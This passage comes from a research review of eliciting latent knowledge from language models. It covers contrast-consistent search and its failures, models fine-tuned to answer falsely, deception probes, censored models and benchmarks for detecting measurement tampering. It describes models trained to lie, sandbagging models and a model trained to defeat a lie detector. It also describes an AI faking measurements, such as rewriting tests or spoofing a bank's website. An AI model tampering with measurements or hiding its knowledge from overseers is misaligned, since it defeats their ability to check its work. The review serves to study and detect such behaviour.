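- CCS can recover superhuman knowledge;
- CCS can catch a model that is actively deceiving people;
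- the method is ready for real applications.

### Other features that satisfy the loss

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) disputes the assumption that few features behave like truth. It proves that any way of dividing questions into two groups can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly.

Let $h(q)$ be any rule that gives each question $q$ a 0 or a 1, and suppose a probe sets $p^+ = h(q)$ and $p^- = 1-h(q)$. The consistency term is then

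$$\big[h(q)-(1-(1-h(q)))\big]^2 = 0$$

The confidence term is also zero, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. For instance, let $h(q)$ be 1 if the question mentions an animal. This probe answers both questions in the table above correctly. It also confidently answers "Yes" to "Are cats reptiles?", and its loss is still zero.

A second theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any set of answers, however wrong, another probe gives those answers and has the same loss. Wherever the original probe disagrees with the answers, the new one replaces both probabilities with 1 minus their value, so that 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The theorem holds for a slightly corrected loss whose confidence term treats values near 1 the same way as values near 0.

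The theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe can represent them or that training would find them. CCS could still work if truth happened to be the easiest suitable feature to find, but that would depend on the particular network and prompts, and the loss gives no reason to expect it.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds, using Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and two versions of T5. In the first experiment, they added the word "Banana" to a random half of their film reviews and "Shed" to the rest. Both texts in a contrast pair had the same word at the end, so a probe that detected only the word would give them equal probabilities and fail the consistency test. But a probe could pass by responding to the combination of the word and the label. With Chinchilla, many of the CCS probes did this, separating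 "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly but telling positive reviews from negative ones no better than chance.

Nobody would add such words to a real dataset, so Farquhar and colleagues next inserted the opinion of a character called Alice. The prompt described her as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. CCS predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. So did two standard ways of finding patterns without labels, principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the direction in which the data vary most, and k-means clustering. Logistic regression trained on correct labels still predicted the sentiment well, so the activations still contained that information. An instruction-tuned version of T5 was more resistant, and Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a similar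 result.

This resembles a human simulator. However, Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the label at the end of the text, rather than representing her beliefs.

In a subtler version, the examples in the prompt showed Alice deliberately giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but the prompt did not include her answer to the new question. With Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, predicted the answer she would give. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer, and every method stayed accurate with the instruction-tuned T5.

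Farquhar and colleagues also found that results depended on the prompt even when they added no distraction. On questions about common misconceptions, the answers drawn from Chinchilla's activations were more accurate when the prompt told the model to interpret each question literally. A researcher who knew the correct answers could use them to choose the better prompt, but couldn't do this for questions that nobody can answer.

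CCS and PCA agreed on more answers than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. PCA does not use consistency, so the contrast pairs probably account for much of CCS's success and its loss function for little. Burns and colleagues also found little difference between the methods, with a version of PCA averaging 70.1% and CCS 71.2%.

After this work, five of the six researchers on the Farquhar team reported being more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to be directly helpful for implementing alignment strategies, and about 70% confident of the same for unsupervised consistency-based methods in general. Their main doubt about future methods is that a capable model may represent the beliefs of many people and other AI systems, all about as consistent as its own. That would defeat Burns's plan to list the few truth-like features and choose among them. They tried to demonstrate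 this problem by making CCS discover the mistaken beliefs that go with a political stance, but got only inconsistent, inaccurate probes.

They said they would be more optimistic if someone showed that a model encodes its own knowledge differently from knowledge it simulates, or found an objective way to tell whether a probe had recovered the model's own knowledge. They still thought partial solutions to ELK were possible, though hard, and that training probes with labels was a good place to start in many average-case situations.

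### What random directions achieve

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger (2023) reran CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only the datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. He compared CCS with untrained probes that had random weights. On some of the easier datasets, the random probes averaged 75%, partly because a probe's answers can be reversed, so one that gets 25% right counts as getting 75% right. The random probes are therefore a fairer baseline than 50%, though CCS was still clearly better than they were. In the comments, one of the creators of CCS noted that going from 75% to 95% cuts errors by a factor of five.

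Roger next looked for other directions that would work just as well. He ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to the earlier ones, until he had 20. Accuracy declined only slightly. On UnifiedQA, for example, the first direction reached 92% and the second 91%. Combinations of these directions often worked too, so he concluded that choosing the right one would take at least 20 bits of information, enough to choose among about a million candidates, whereas Burns had hoped to need only a few bits.

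The CCS researcher answered that the 20 directions may all express the same feature. Suppose the activations are $(1, 1)$ for every true statement and $(-1, -1)$ for every false one. A probe that reads only the first number and a probe that reads only the second have directions at right angles, but they give the same answers. Another of Roger's experiments supports this reply. He used the labels to calculate the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, then removed that direction from the activations. The accuracy of both CCS and probes trained with labels fell to about 50%. So there may be far fewer than a million features to choose from. But even if there is only one, we cannot tell from these datasets whether it represents truth or human opinion.

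Roger also checked whether the probes had the consistency that CCS is meant to produce. A probe that gives 0.4 to every text has a loss of $0.4^2 + (0.8-1)^2 = 0.2$. On questions outside their training data, the CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than that, often because they classified both answers to a question as true or both as false. They could still get most questions right by giving the correct answer a higher score than the wrong one. So high accuracy does not show that a probe tracks something that behaves like truth.

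GPT-J was also sensitive to small changes at the end of a text. When Roger applied CCS to its last layer, adding a remark such as "That's right!" could make CCS much less accurate, although probes trained with labels still worked. Using activations from eight layers earlier reduced the problem. He suggests that the last layer mostly holds what the model needs to predict the next word, which may no longer depend on whether the statement was true.

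### From directions to coherent labels

One line of later work keeps the idea of CCS and tries to remove distractions more thoroughly. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the weakness of CCS to the assumption that knowledge is the most prominent difference left within the contrast pairs after normalization. Normalization removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge. If researchers knew about the words "Banana" and "Shed", they could remove that distraction too by normalizing the two groups of pairs separately. This would not work for human opinion, because it matches the truth on nearly every question that researchers can check, so removing it would also remove most of the difference between true and false.

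*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) introduces internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another, rather than for a direction in the activations. For example, if a model is shown solutions to sums, with correct ones labeled "true" and incorrect ones "false", it can predict the label of the next solution, but it can't if the labels are random.

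1. The pretrained model gives every example a first label, and the algorithm changes labels that contradict one another. For instance, two different answers to the same sum cannot both be correct.
2. The algorithm divides the examples into several groups, keeping those with logical connections together.
3. For each group, it trains the model on the labels of all the other groups, has the trained model label this group again, and fixes any new contradictions.
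4. It merges the new labels, trains the model on them, and repeats the process for a set number of rounds.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that ICM and several related methods have matched the performance of models fine-tuned on correct labels. CCS was much weaker in 2022, scoring 12.5 points below a probe trained with labels. The paper explains the newer methods' success by treating the pretrained model as a guide to which patterns are simple. Many sets of answers could fit a task, and coherence favours those to which the model already assigns a high probability as a whole. This helps to prevent overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training examples.

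The same explanation implies that ICM should struggle with concepts that are not natural to the model. Wen and colleagues found that ICM did no better than chance at eliciting an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun. Truth is a far more natural concept than that preference, but so is what an educated person would believe. A model trained on human writing should find either set of labels easy to predict.

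ICM also lacks one of the original attractions of CCS, because it takes its first labels from the model's outputs. Burns and colleagues avoided using outputs because models learn to produce them by imitating people, and they criticized earlier consistency methods for starting from them. ICM can bring out abilities that a model does not show when simply asked a question, and researchers stress-tested unsupervised elicitation further in 2026. But a coherent set of labels could still describe the vault as it appears on the screen rather than its actual state.

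## Experiments with probes on models that know better than they answer

To test whether a probe can recover what a model withholds, researchers need a model that gives wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. Most create one by training or instructing a model to answer truthfully in one context and falsely in another. They then fit a probe to the model's activations in the truthful context and test whether the probe still finds the correct answers in the other. They know the correct answers in both contexts, so they can score the probe.

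A probe that scores well in the truthful context may have learned to detect either the correct answer or the answer the model is about to give, because the two are the same there. Other researchers fit probes to distinguish honest instructions from deceptive ones, and such a probe may only detect the instruction. The experiments below differ mainly in how well they separate these possibilities.

### "Quirky" language models

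Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 96 models of this kind. They took eight language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, small by 2026 standards, and fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each of 12 datasets. Every question named a character, and they trained the models to answer correctly when the name was Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it was Bob.

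Bob's mistakes follow rules. In addition problems, he accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects "41 + 23 = 64" and accepts "41 + 23 = 74". He calls a product review positive if it contains any of 2,000 positive words, even if the reviewer hated the product. He says a city is the capital of its region if it is the region's largest city. Some of these answers are right, since the largest city is often the capital. The other datasets cover subtraction, multiplication, squares, modular addition, science questions, logical implication, book authors, and the populations and hemispheres of cities.

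Each dataset also has a measure of difficulty, such as the size of the smaller number in a sum. Mallen and colleagues called the easiest quarter of the questions easy and the hardest quarter hard. In their most demanding test, they trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. This imitates the situation of a developer who can check only easy answers and whose model may answer falsely when questions get harder.

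They measured success by the share of a performance gap that a probe recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{probe}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. On hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79, about three quarters of the way from floor to ceiling. The table shows the percentage of this gap that each of the seven kinds of probe recovered.

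| Probe | Alice's questions to Bob's | Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89 | 75 |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 85 | 72 |
| Logistic regression | 81 | 68 |
| Difference in means | 76 | 69 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73 | 60 |
| CCS | 66 | 54 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | 66 | 54 |

A difference-in-means probe uses the direction from the average activation of false examples to that of true ones. Linear discriminant analysis also accounts for how the activations vary within each group. The two unsupervised methods, CCS and PCA, did worst. When Mallen and colleagues trained them on all the questions, including hard ones that nobody can label, the shares recovered on Bob's hard questions fell to 15% for CCS and 36% for PCA.

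Results varied considerably around these averages. On capitals and book authors, the models barely learned Bob's mistakes, so the floor was close to the ceiling and the ratio means little. On science questions, the probe that did best overall recovered only 40%. Results also depended on how the questions were worded. On Mistral 7B, CCS recovered 67% with a single question template but about zero with a mixture of at least ten, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%.

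### Why the middle layers worked best

Probes on the early layers detected little. On the middle layers, probes trained on Alice's questions usually still predicted the correct answers when Bob's name appeared. On later layers, some predicted Bob's answers instead.

A likely reason is the one Roger suggested for GPT-J, that the last layers mostly prepare the model's next word. On Alice's questions, a probe that detects the next word scores as well as one that detects the correct answer, so training on them does not favor the correct answer. The next word may also be easier to detect near the output. The last layers still contained information about the correct answer. When Mallen and colleagues trained a final-layer probe on correct labels in Bob's contexts, it reached an AUROC of 0.862 on his hard questions, against 0.867 for Alice's.

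A developer would have to choose a layer without knowing when the model answers falsely. Mallen and colleagues therefore took the earliest layer where the probe's AUROC, on data like its training data, exceeded 0.5 by at least 95% as much as it did on the best layer. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, any layer with at least 0.88 qualifies. The rule requires no examples of Bob's answers. However, the evidence for it comes from models whose false answers the experimenters could recognize, and a different model might start to favour the answer it is about to give at an earlier layer.

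The same experiments included an anomaly detector, which raises an alarm but does not give the correct answer. Mallen and colleagues collected the probe's scores from every layer for each of Alice's easy questions and fitted a multidimensional bell curve to these sets of scores. They then measured how far a new question's scores lay from the centre, allowing for how the scores normally vary together. The best versions distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.95, with values close to 1 on most arithmetic datasets.

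This resembles a crude form of ARC's mechanistic anomaly detection, without the explanation of the network that ARC wants. The test counted every question with Bob's name as an anomaly, including those that Bob answers correctly, so the AUROC measures how well the detector recognizes that the model is answering as Bob. That is easier than recognizing a false answer. A real user would also need a threshold that didn't flag honest answers just because the questions were harder than those in the reference set.

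### The correct answer or the expected answer

Mallen and colleagues noticed that training a probe on Alice's questions doesn't determine whether it detects the correct answer or the model's output. This ambiguity did little harm in the middle layers of their models. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly it can mislead someone who uses the final layer.

In the experiment, a prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with one of two letters, and the letters' meanings change from trial to trial so that a probe cannot succeed just by predicting which letter the model will output.

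| Who asks | Secret bit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The secret bit and the expected answer are identical in every ally trial. A researcher who trains a probe on ally trials to find the bit gives it exactly the same labels as one who wants to find the expected answer, and so gets exactly the same probe. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing". In rival trials the two labels are opposites, so any pair of trials that the probe ranks correctly for one label is in the wrong order for the other. Hence

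$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{secret bit}} + \text{AUROC}_{\text{expected answer}} = 1$$

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for telling allies the truth and lying to rivals, and trained it until it lied in every rival trial. The experiment used three training runs, with 1,000 trials of the game from each and about 150 rival trials held back for testing. Probes trained on the final layer in ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the secret bit in rival trials and therefore, by the equation above, 0.994 for the expected answer. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials, with the secret bit as the label, reached 1.000 on the same activations. Four more training runs, on three different base models, gave between 0.000 and 0.056 for the ally-trained probes and 1.000 for the probes trained on both kinds of trial.

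The model still represented the secret bit and had not learned to hide it, though a researcher who saw only the 0.006 might conclude otherwise. The ally-trained probes also often ranked the rival trials perfectly at earlier layers, which agrees with what Mallen and colleagues found. But nothing in the ally trials shows how a probe will rank the rival trials. Two probes for Llama-3.1-8B were both perfectly accurate on the ally trials, but on the rival trials for one version of the instructions, the probe fitted to that version's ally trials scored 0.080 and the probe fitted to a different version scored 0.986.

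Training probes on both kinds of trial fixes the problem, but it requires correctly labeled examples of the model lying, which a developer who has never caught the model lying doesn't have. Some of the improvement may also come from the extra data, since the mixed probes had about twice as many training examples.

Because the prompt states the secret bit, the successful probes may have detected a copy that the model carried forward without using. Jayabahu tested this with a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A mixed probe on Gemma then did no better than chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, as one would expect if the model was computing the bit. But the models with this harder task lied less consistently, deceiving the rival in 55% and 64% of trials in two of the experiments. And when Jayabahu pushed the activations of one reward-trained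 Gemma model along the mixed probe's direction in the original game, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful, which gave little sign that the model relied on that direction in choosing its answer.

### The correct answer or the instruction

Researchers often train deception probes by labelling each example according to whether the prompt told the model to be honest or to deceive. Jayabahu inserted responses that did not mention the secret bit, so none of them could be a lie about it. The probes still distinguished the two kinds of instruction. A high score on such a test may therefore show only that the probe detects the instruction.

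*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) avoids this by comparing possible answers to the same question. The method imitates the concealed information test, in which an investigator shows a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to the true one.

1. Collect multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly when nothing gives it a reason to conceal its knowledge.
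2. Record the activations at the last token of each option. Subtract the average for the wrong options from the activations for the right one, and average these differences over all the questions. The result is a direction.
3. For a new question, measure how far each option's activations lie along this direction. The option with the highest score is the one that the model "recognizes".

An instruction to lie applies equally to all the options, so a signal that reflected only the instruction could not favour the correct one. Having more than two options also helps to separate the correct answer from the model's output, because with only two, a probe can find the correct answer by detecting the lie and choosing the other option. Dingeto had such a probe, which scored 0.985 but fell to chance when trained on honest answers and tested on dishonest ones. The new method still worked under that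 test.

Across eight models from five families, all instructed to answer wrongly, the method picked the correct option with an accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87. Chance was 0.25, but a fairer baseline is the accuracy of 0.28 to 0.40 on questions whose answers the models did not know, because the wording of the options can give away the answer. The method also worked on models that other researchers had trained to conceal abilities. It reached 0.93 on a model that needs a password to answer well and 0.90 on one with a defence called circuit-breaking, against a baseline near 0.30 for both.

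After Dingeto used a technique for removing knowledge from Gemma-2-9B, accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions whose answers the model had never known. So the method can help distinguish a model that is withholding an answer from one that no longer has it in readable form. It does not show that the knowledge is permanently gone, since further training can sometimes bring it back.

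Dingeto also tested whether the model uses the direction. Pushing the activations of a wrong option along it made Gemma-2-9B choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. This is better evidence of knowledge than accuracy alone, though the effect was modest. Like the middle-layer probes on quirky models, the method worked best partway through the network and poorly near the output. Several of the models came from a single training run. Dingeto also found that a model trained to defeat the method could do so.

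### When the model's output is enough

Even a successful probe can be unnecessary if the model's output scores already contain the information it finds. Before a model produces a token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. If it must choose between YES and NO, it answers YES whenever the margin is above zero, where the margin is the score for YES minus the score for NO. The margin contains more information than the answer, and anyone with access to the output scores can calculate it without looking at internal activations.

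Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, compared probes with this margin. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 1,200 logic problems and asked whether a conclusion followed from the premises. The model answered YES every time, which was correct for exactly half of the problems. A probe had an AUROC of 0.964, even on types of argument that were not in its training data.

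The margin alone had an AUROC of 0.887, so this is a less striking case of hidden knowledge than it looks. The margin was above zero for every problem but usually larger when the conclusion was valid. Suppose it is 3.5 for a valid conclusion and 2.4 for an invalid one. The model answers YES to both, but moving the threshold from 0 to 2.93, the average value that Villuri and colleagues found by cross-validation, gets both right. Moving the threshold raised accuracy over all 1,200 problems to 81%. The researchers got the same accuracy without labels by putting the threshold at the median margin, which requires knowing only that half of the conclusions are valid. The probe did add something, since it was right 90% of the time. Its AUROC was 0.076 higher than the margin's here, but less than 0.01 higher for a model with 8 billion parameters.

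Villuri and colleagues also checked whether the probe needed the premises. When they removed them, a probe still had an AUROC of 0.817, because some of the false conclusions sounded implausible on their own. A cleaner test used conclusions with the same words as the valid ones but with the roles exchanged. For these, the AUROC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them, so the probe detected some reasoning. On long paths through a maze, which the model could not follow, both the margin and the probe were close to chance.

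When models write out their own conclusions, the text alone can predict correctness better than a probe. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten simple features of the text, such as length and format, predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.95, compared with about 0.82 for a probe. The models tended to fail by writing fragments, which anyone reading the text could see.

Bob's rule makes a model prefer 74 to 64 as the sum of 41 and 23, so no choice of threshold would correct the error. Dingeto's models fall somewhere in between. The task was to distinguish wrong answers that conceal knowledge from wrong answers that reflect ignorance. For the password-locked model, the method based on internals had an AUROC of 0.892, and the method based on signs in the output had 0.845. For the circuit-broken model, the output method did slightly better, at 0.860 against 0.848. Combining the two methods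 gave the best results for both models.

### Errors that experimenters did not create

Quirky models are easier to probe for several reasons. They had their knowledge before the fine-tuning that added Bob's mistakes, and that fine-tuning changed them only slightly because it adjusted just a small set of added weights. When Mallen and colleagues adjusted all the weights instead, the share of the gap that the best probe recovered fell from 76% to 69%. A name in the prompt also marks exactly where the errors occur. Ordinary training might produce a gap between what a model knows and what it says with no such marker, for example if the model learns to copy people's mistakes or to make persuasive sales claims.

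The bias toward YES in Qwen3-0.6B is an error that nobody introduced for an experiment. Villuri and colleagues found a similar bias in the model before it was trained to follow instructions, so the bias came from learning to predict text. Access to the output scores was mostly enough to correct it.

Censored models provide a more demanding test. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misrepresent subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, yet the models sometimes answer questions about them correctly. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on 90 questions about such subjects. To score the answers, they collected more than 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, and had a different model check them. They chose questions that Qwen3-32B often got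 wrong, so their results do not show how often it is wrong in general.

Several simple techniques brought out more facts. One presented the question without chat formatting, as part of a document for the model to continue. Another put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before the question. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty also worked, and had the largest effect on the smaller model. Ten responses to each question from that model contained 73% of the facts after fine-tuning, up from 26%. None of the training examples concerned censored subjects, so the facts must already have been stored in the model. The first two techniques also worked on DeepSeek-R1 and two other large models, but no technique eliminated false answers.

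These techniques may work more by disrupting the censorship than by encouraging honesty. Casademunt and colleagues found that filling the context with ordinary conversation or fine-tuning on a standard set of chat examples also made the answers more truthful.

Casademunt and colleagues also tried to detect false answers without changing them. They trained probes on pairs of examples that differed only in whether the model had been instructed to be accurate or inaccurate. The response was the same in both, such as naming the blue whale as the largest mammal. The probes could also distinguish true from false answers about censored subjects, where the prompt contained no instruction to lie. The researchers take this as further evidence that the models represent whether their censored statements are true, but the probes could have been responding to something else that the false answers share,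 such as an official tone. The result also depended partly on known answers, because the researchers chose the wording of the instructions and the layer partly by performance on ten other censored questions.

When the censored model was asked to judge its own answer, presented as another model's, it did almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini. The probe was less accurate than this self-judging method for Qwen3-32B and about as accurate for the smaller model, though it took less compute. Asking a model directly whether its last response was inaccurate was less reliable, and the smaller model said yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

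Censored models are a more realistic test than quirky ones because nobody designed their errors to suit an experiment. But their developers chose which subjects to censor, and researchers could find the correct facts elsewhere. Mallen and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a model never bases its answers on what is true, but its answers match the truth wherever people can check them. None of these experiments tested such a model, which has no truthful context like Alice's in which to train a probe.

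## Experiments on detecting tampered measurements

A model that forecasts sensor readings comes close to the harder case that Mallen and colleagues describe. Its output matches the truth wherever the sensors are accurate, but it forecasts the readings even when they differ from what happened. They differ under measurement tampering, which means making measurements show a good result that did not occur. For example, an AI that earns reward when its code passes a set of tests might rewrite the tests so that they always pass.

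Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built four datasets to test whether researchers can use a forecasting model's internals to detect tampering (*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, 2023).

### The diamond vault in code

One dataset turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. Each program creates a vault, which is a list containing a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" then take several actions that may change the list or the functions that inspect it. Finally, the program measures whether the greatest shine of any object in the vault is 5, whether the greatest hardness is 5, and whether a text description of the contents contains the word "Diamond". A language model reads the program without its output and has to predict whether each measurement will be positive.

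In one program, all three measurements are wrong:

1. The protector replaces the function that measures shine with one that always returns 5.
2. The protector puts a rock as hard as a diamond at the front of the list.
3. The protector replaces the text description with a fixed one that mentions a diamond.
4. The robber takes the last object in the list, which is the diamond.

Only the rock remains, but every measurement indicates a diamond. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive. If the protector had skipped the third step, the description would have disagreed with the other two measurements and revealed the tampering.

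| Case | Is the diamond there? | Shine | Hardness | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real positive | Yes | + | + | + |
| Fake positive | No | + | + | + |
| Inconsistent (one example) | No | + | + | − |
| Negative | No | − | − | − |

### Trusted and untrusted data

Trusted data come from situations that people understand well enough to rule out tampering, so the measurements there can serve as correct labels. Untrusted data come from a wider range of situations, where some measurements may be fake and nobody knows which ones. A developer might have both kinds after training an AI to imitate people and then training it further by trial and error, if its later actions became hard to understand.

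For the vault, Roger and colleagues wrote 29 templates for easy actions, which never produce a positive measurement once the diamond is gone, and 76 for hard ones. The 5,000 trusted programs use only easy actions, and half of them keep the diamond. The 20,000 untrusted programs use both kinds. Of the untrusted programs, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, 35% are negative on every measurement, and 15% are inconsistent. So the diamond is missing in one in five untrusted programs where all three measurements are positive.

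Anyone building a detector may use the text of every program, its measurements, and whether it is trusted, but not the true location of the diamond in untrusted programs. Roger and colleagues used that location to score the detectors, train a comparison probe, and choose which techniques to feature in the paper. The selection may make the featured results look slightly better than a developer without labels could expect.

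The metric is an AUROC for ranking real positives above fake ones, computed only on cases where every measurement is positive. A detector that only predicted the measurements, even perfectly, would get 0.5, because it would give real and fake positives the same score.

The test data exclude programs in which the diamond was still there but at least one measurement would have been positive even if it were gone. These programs made up half of the generated data. Without them, a detector can succeed by recognising either a missing diamond or an attempt to tamper. Roger and colleagues accept this because a developer could use either kind of detector to remove the incentive to tamper.

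### Probing for evidence of tampering

The most successful technique uses failed tampering to learn what successful tampering looks like inside the model. It has five steps.

1. Fine-tune a language model on trusted and untrusted programs to forecast each measurement, and also whether all of them will be positive.
2. Freeze the model and record its activations at the last position, where it forecasts whether all the measurements will be positive.
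3. Label all the trusted programs "clean" and the untrusted programs with inconsistent measurements "tampered". Leave out the other untrusted programs.
4. Train a linear probe to tell the two groups apart.
5. Apply the probe to untrusted programs whose measurements are all positive, and treat those that look most like the "tampered" group as likely fakes.

Unlike Jayabahu's probes, this does not require labelled examples of successful deception. However, every program labelled "tampered" is also untrusted, so the probe could fit its training data by detecting hard actions in general. Such a probe would do little to distinguish real positives from fake ones, since both come from the untrusted set.

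### Exclusion fine-tuning

Exclusion fine-tuning relies on a guess about how the model makes its forecasts. Suppose it computes $d$, whether the diamond is there, and separate clues $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ about whether someone has faked each measurement. It then forecasts that measurement $i$ will be positive if $d$ or $c_i$ is true. All three are positive when

$$d \;\lor\; (c_1 \land c_2 \land c_3)$$

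In words, either the diamond is there or someone has faked everything. The technique tries to make the model forget the second half of this formula:

1. Start with the model that forecasts measurements, and keep training it to forecast each individual measurement on all the data.
2. Train its forecast of whether all the measurements will be positive only on trusted programs and on untrusted programs with at least one negative measurement. Exclude the untrusted programs in which all are positive.
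3. Use this last forecast as the score for whether the diamond is there.

After the exclusion, no remaining program has both a missing diamond and three faked measurements, so the answer $d$ is correct on every program that trains the final forecast. The model can make that forecast without the connection from the three clues, but the full formula is also correct on those programs. The answer $d$ resembles a direct translator, and the full formula a human simulator. The method works only if training drops the unwanted connection. It would fail if the model made its final forecast by checking whether its three individual forecasts were all positive.

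Christiano helped to create both techniques, so they are a practical product of the theoretical work on ELK.

### Results on four datasets

The other three datasets replace the vault with different tasks.

- *Generated stories* are plans by a fictional AI that has to make a certain profit. An auditor checks the bank's website, calls the bank and examines the transactions. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the stories and judged both what the auditor would find and whether the money would really be there. In a fake positive, the AI might build a copy of the bank's website and imitate the bank's staff on the phone.
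- *Text properties* gives the model a text and a list of conditions, each of which triggers changes to the text. If the last condition holds, the text gains positive emotions, predictions and a reference to a film. The measurements are whether the changed text has these three features, and the task is to determine whether the last condition held. Other conditions can trigger similar changes and so produce a fake positive.
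- *Function correctness* asks whether a program does what its description requires, and the measurements are whether it passes each test. A function that should add two numbers but doubles the first one passes the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4.

For each dataset, Roger and colleagues used the smallest model that could forecast the measurements. They compared their techniques with two baselines, a model fine-tuned only on trusted data and the ordinary measurement forecaster, which might at least be more confident about real positives than fake ones. The ceiling was a probe trained on the correct labels.

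| Dataset | Model and parameters | Probing for evidence of tampering | Exclusion fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | CodeGen, 350 million | Better than baselines | Better than baselines |
| Generated stories | Pythia, 1.4 billion | Best technique, far from perfect | Did not work |
| Text properties | MPT, 7 billion | Better than baselines, well below the ceiling | Did not work |
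| Function correctness | CodeGen, 2 billion | Worse than baselines | Worse than baselines |

Two other techniques also beat the baselines on the vault programs. One looks for the untrusted positives that differ most from trusted ones. The other removes the direction in the activations that indicates whether all measurements are positive, then trains a new probe on trusted data. Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about how close the best techniques came to the ceiling. When they discuss the vault results, they say that none came close, but in their summary table they list four that did. For the stories, they report that the ceiling was nearly perfect and that no technique approached it, but in their conclusion they describe the vault and story results together as almost matching probes trained on correct labels.

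Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, later retested probing for evidence of tampering and got higher scores. They report AUROCs of 0.985 on the vault programs and 0.961 on the stories, and give the earlier figures as 0.95 and 0.86. They suspect the difference comes from random starting weights and the order of the training data, though they do not rule out a more important cause, and they warn against comparing the two sets of results directly. If chance differences in training can move a score from 0.86 to 0.96, one successful run is weak evidence about how well the technique will work on the next model.

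The vault results extended to unfamiliar actions. Roger and colleagues had left a quarter of the hard templates out of each version of the dataset, and the techniques performed about as well on programs that used only the held-out templates. The researchers also set a threshold without labels by assuming that the probe's scores formed two overlapping bell curves, one for fake positives and one for real ones. They chose the threshold that should let through 5% of the fakes, and it let through 3.8%. They caution that real data might contain several kinds of fake, whose scores would not form a single bell curve.

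Another check makes the vault a less convincing test of what a model already knows. When Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords, symbols and common words with random letters, the detectors' scores hardly changed. The model had apparently learned most of the useful patterns from the thousands of generated programs rather than from its earlier training on code. Real tampering might not have such regular patterns.

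### Why tampering might be easier to detect

Roger and colleagues think that tampering may be notably easier to detect than hidden facts in general, because it has two features that a detector can use. They call this view quite speculative.

A failed attempt at tampering can leave evidence. If an AI hacks only one of two cameras, their footage won't match. When an honest plan fails, both cameras show that the diamond is gone. Probing for evidence of tampering relies on this difference.

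The other feature is that faked measurements agree for a different reason from real ones. On a quiet night, the cameras agree because they are filming the same diamond. If the predictor's forecast for the first camera depends on its usual feature for the diamond, the second camera should show a diamond too, but if it depends on a photograph over the first lens, it doesn't tell us what the second camera will show. ARC's mechanistic anomaly detection would try to detect the same difference, and exclusion fine-tuning is a crude attempt to use it without an explanation of the network.

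The four datasets partly test the argument. The researchers judge that failed tampering leaves strong evidence in the vault programs and the stories but not in the other two datasets. Inconsistent tests, for example, often mean only that a programmer made an honest mistake. Probing for evidence of tampering did well on the first two datasets, less well on text properties, and badly on function correctness, which roughly fits the argument. But the models also forecast the measurements less accurately on the last two, with AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.84, compared with more than 0.9 on the first two. A model that cannot forecast the measurements well may not represent the tampering, so the results do not show whether weak evidence or poor forecasting mattered more.

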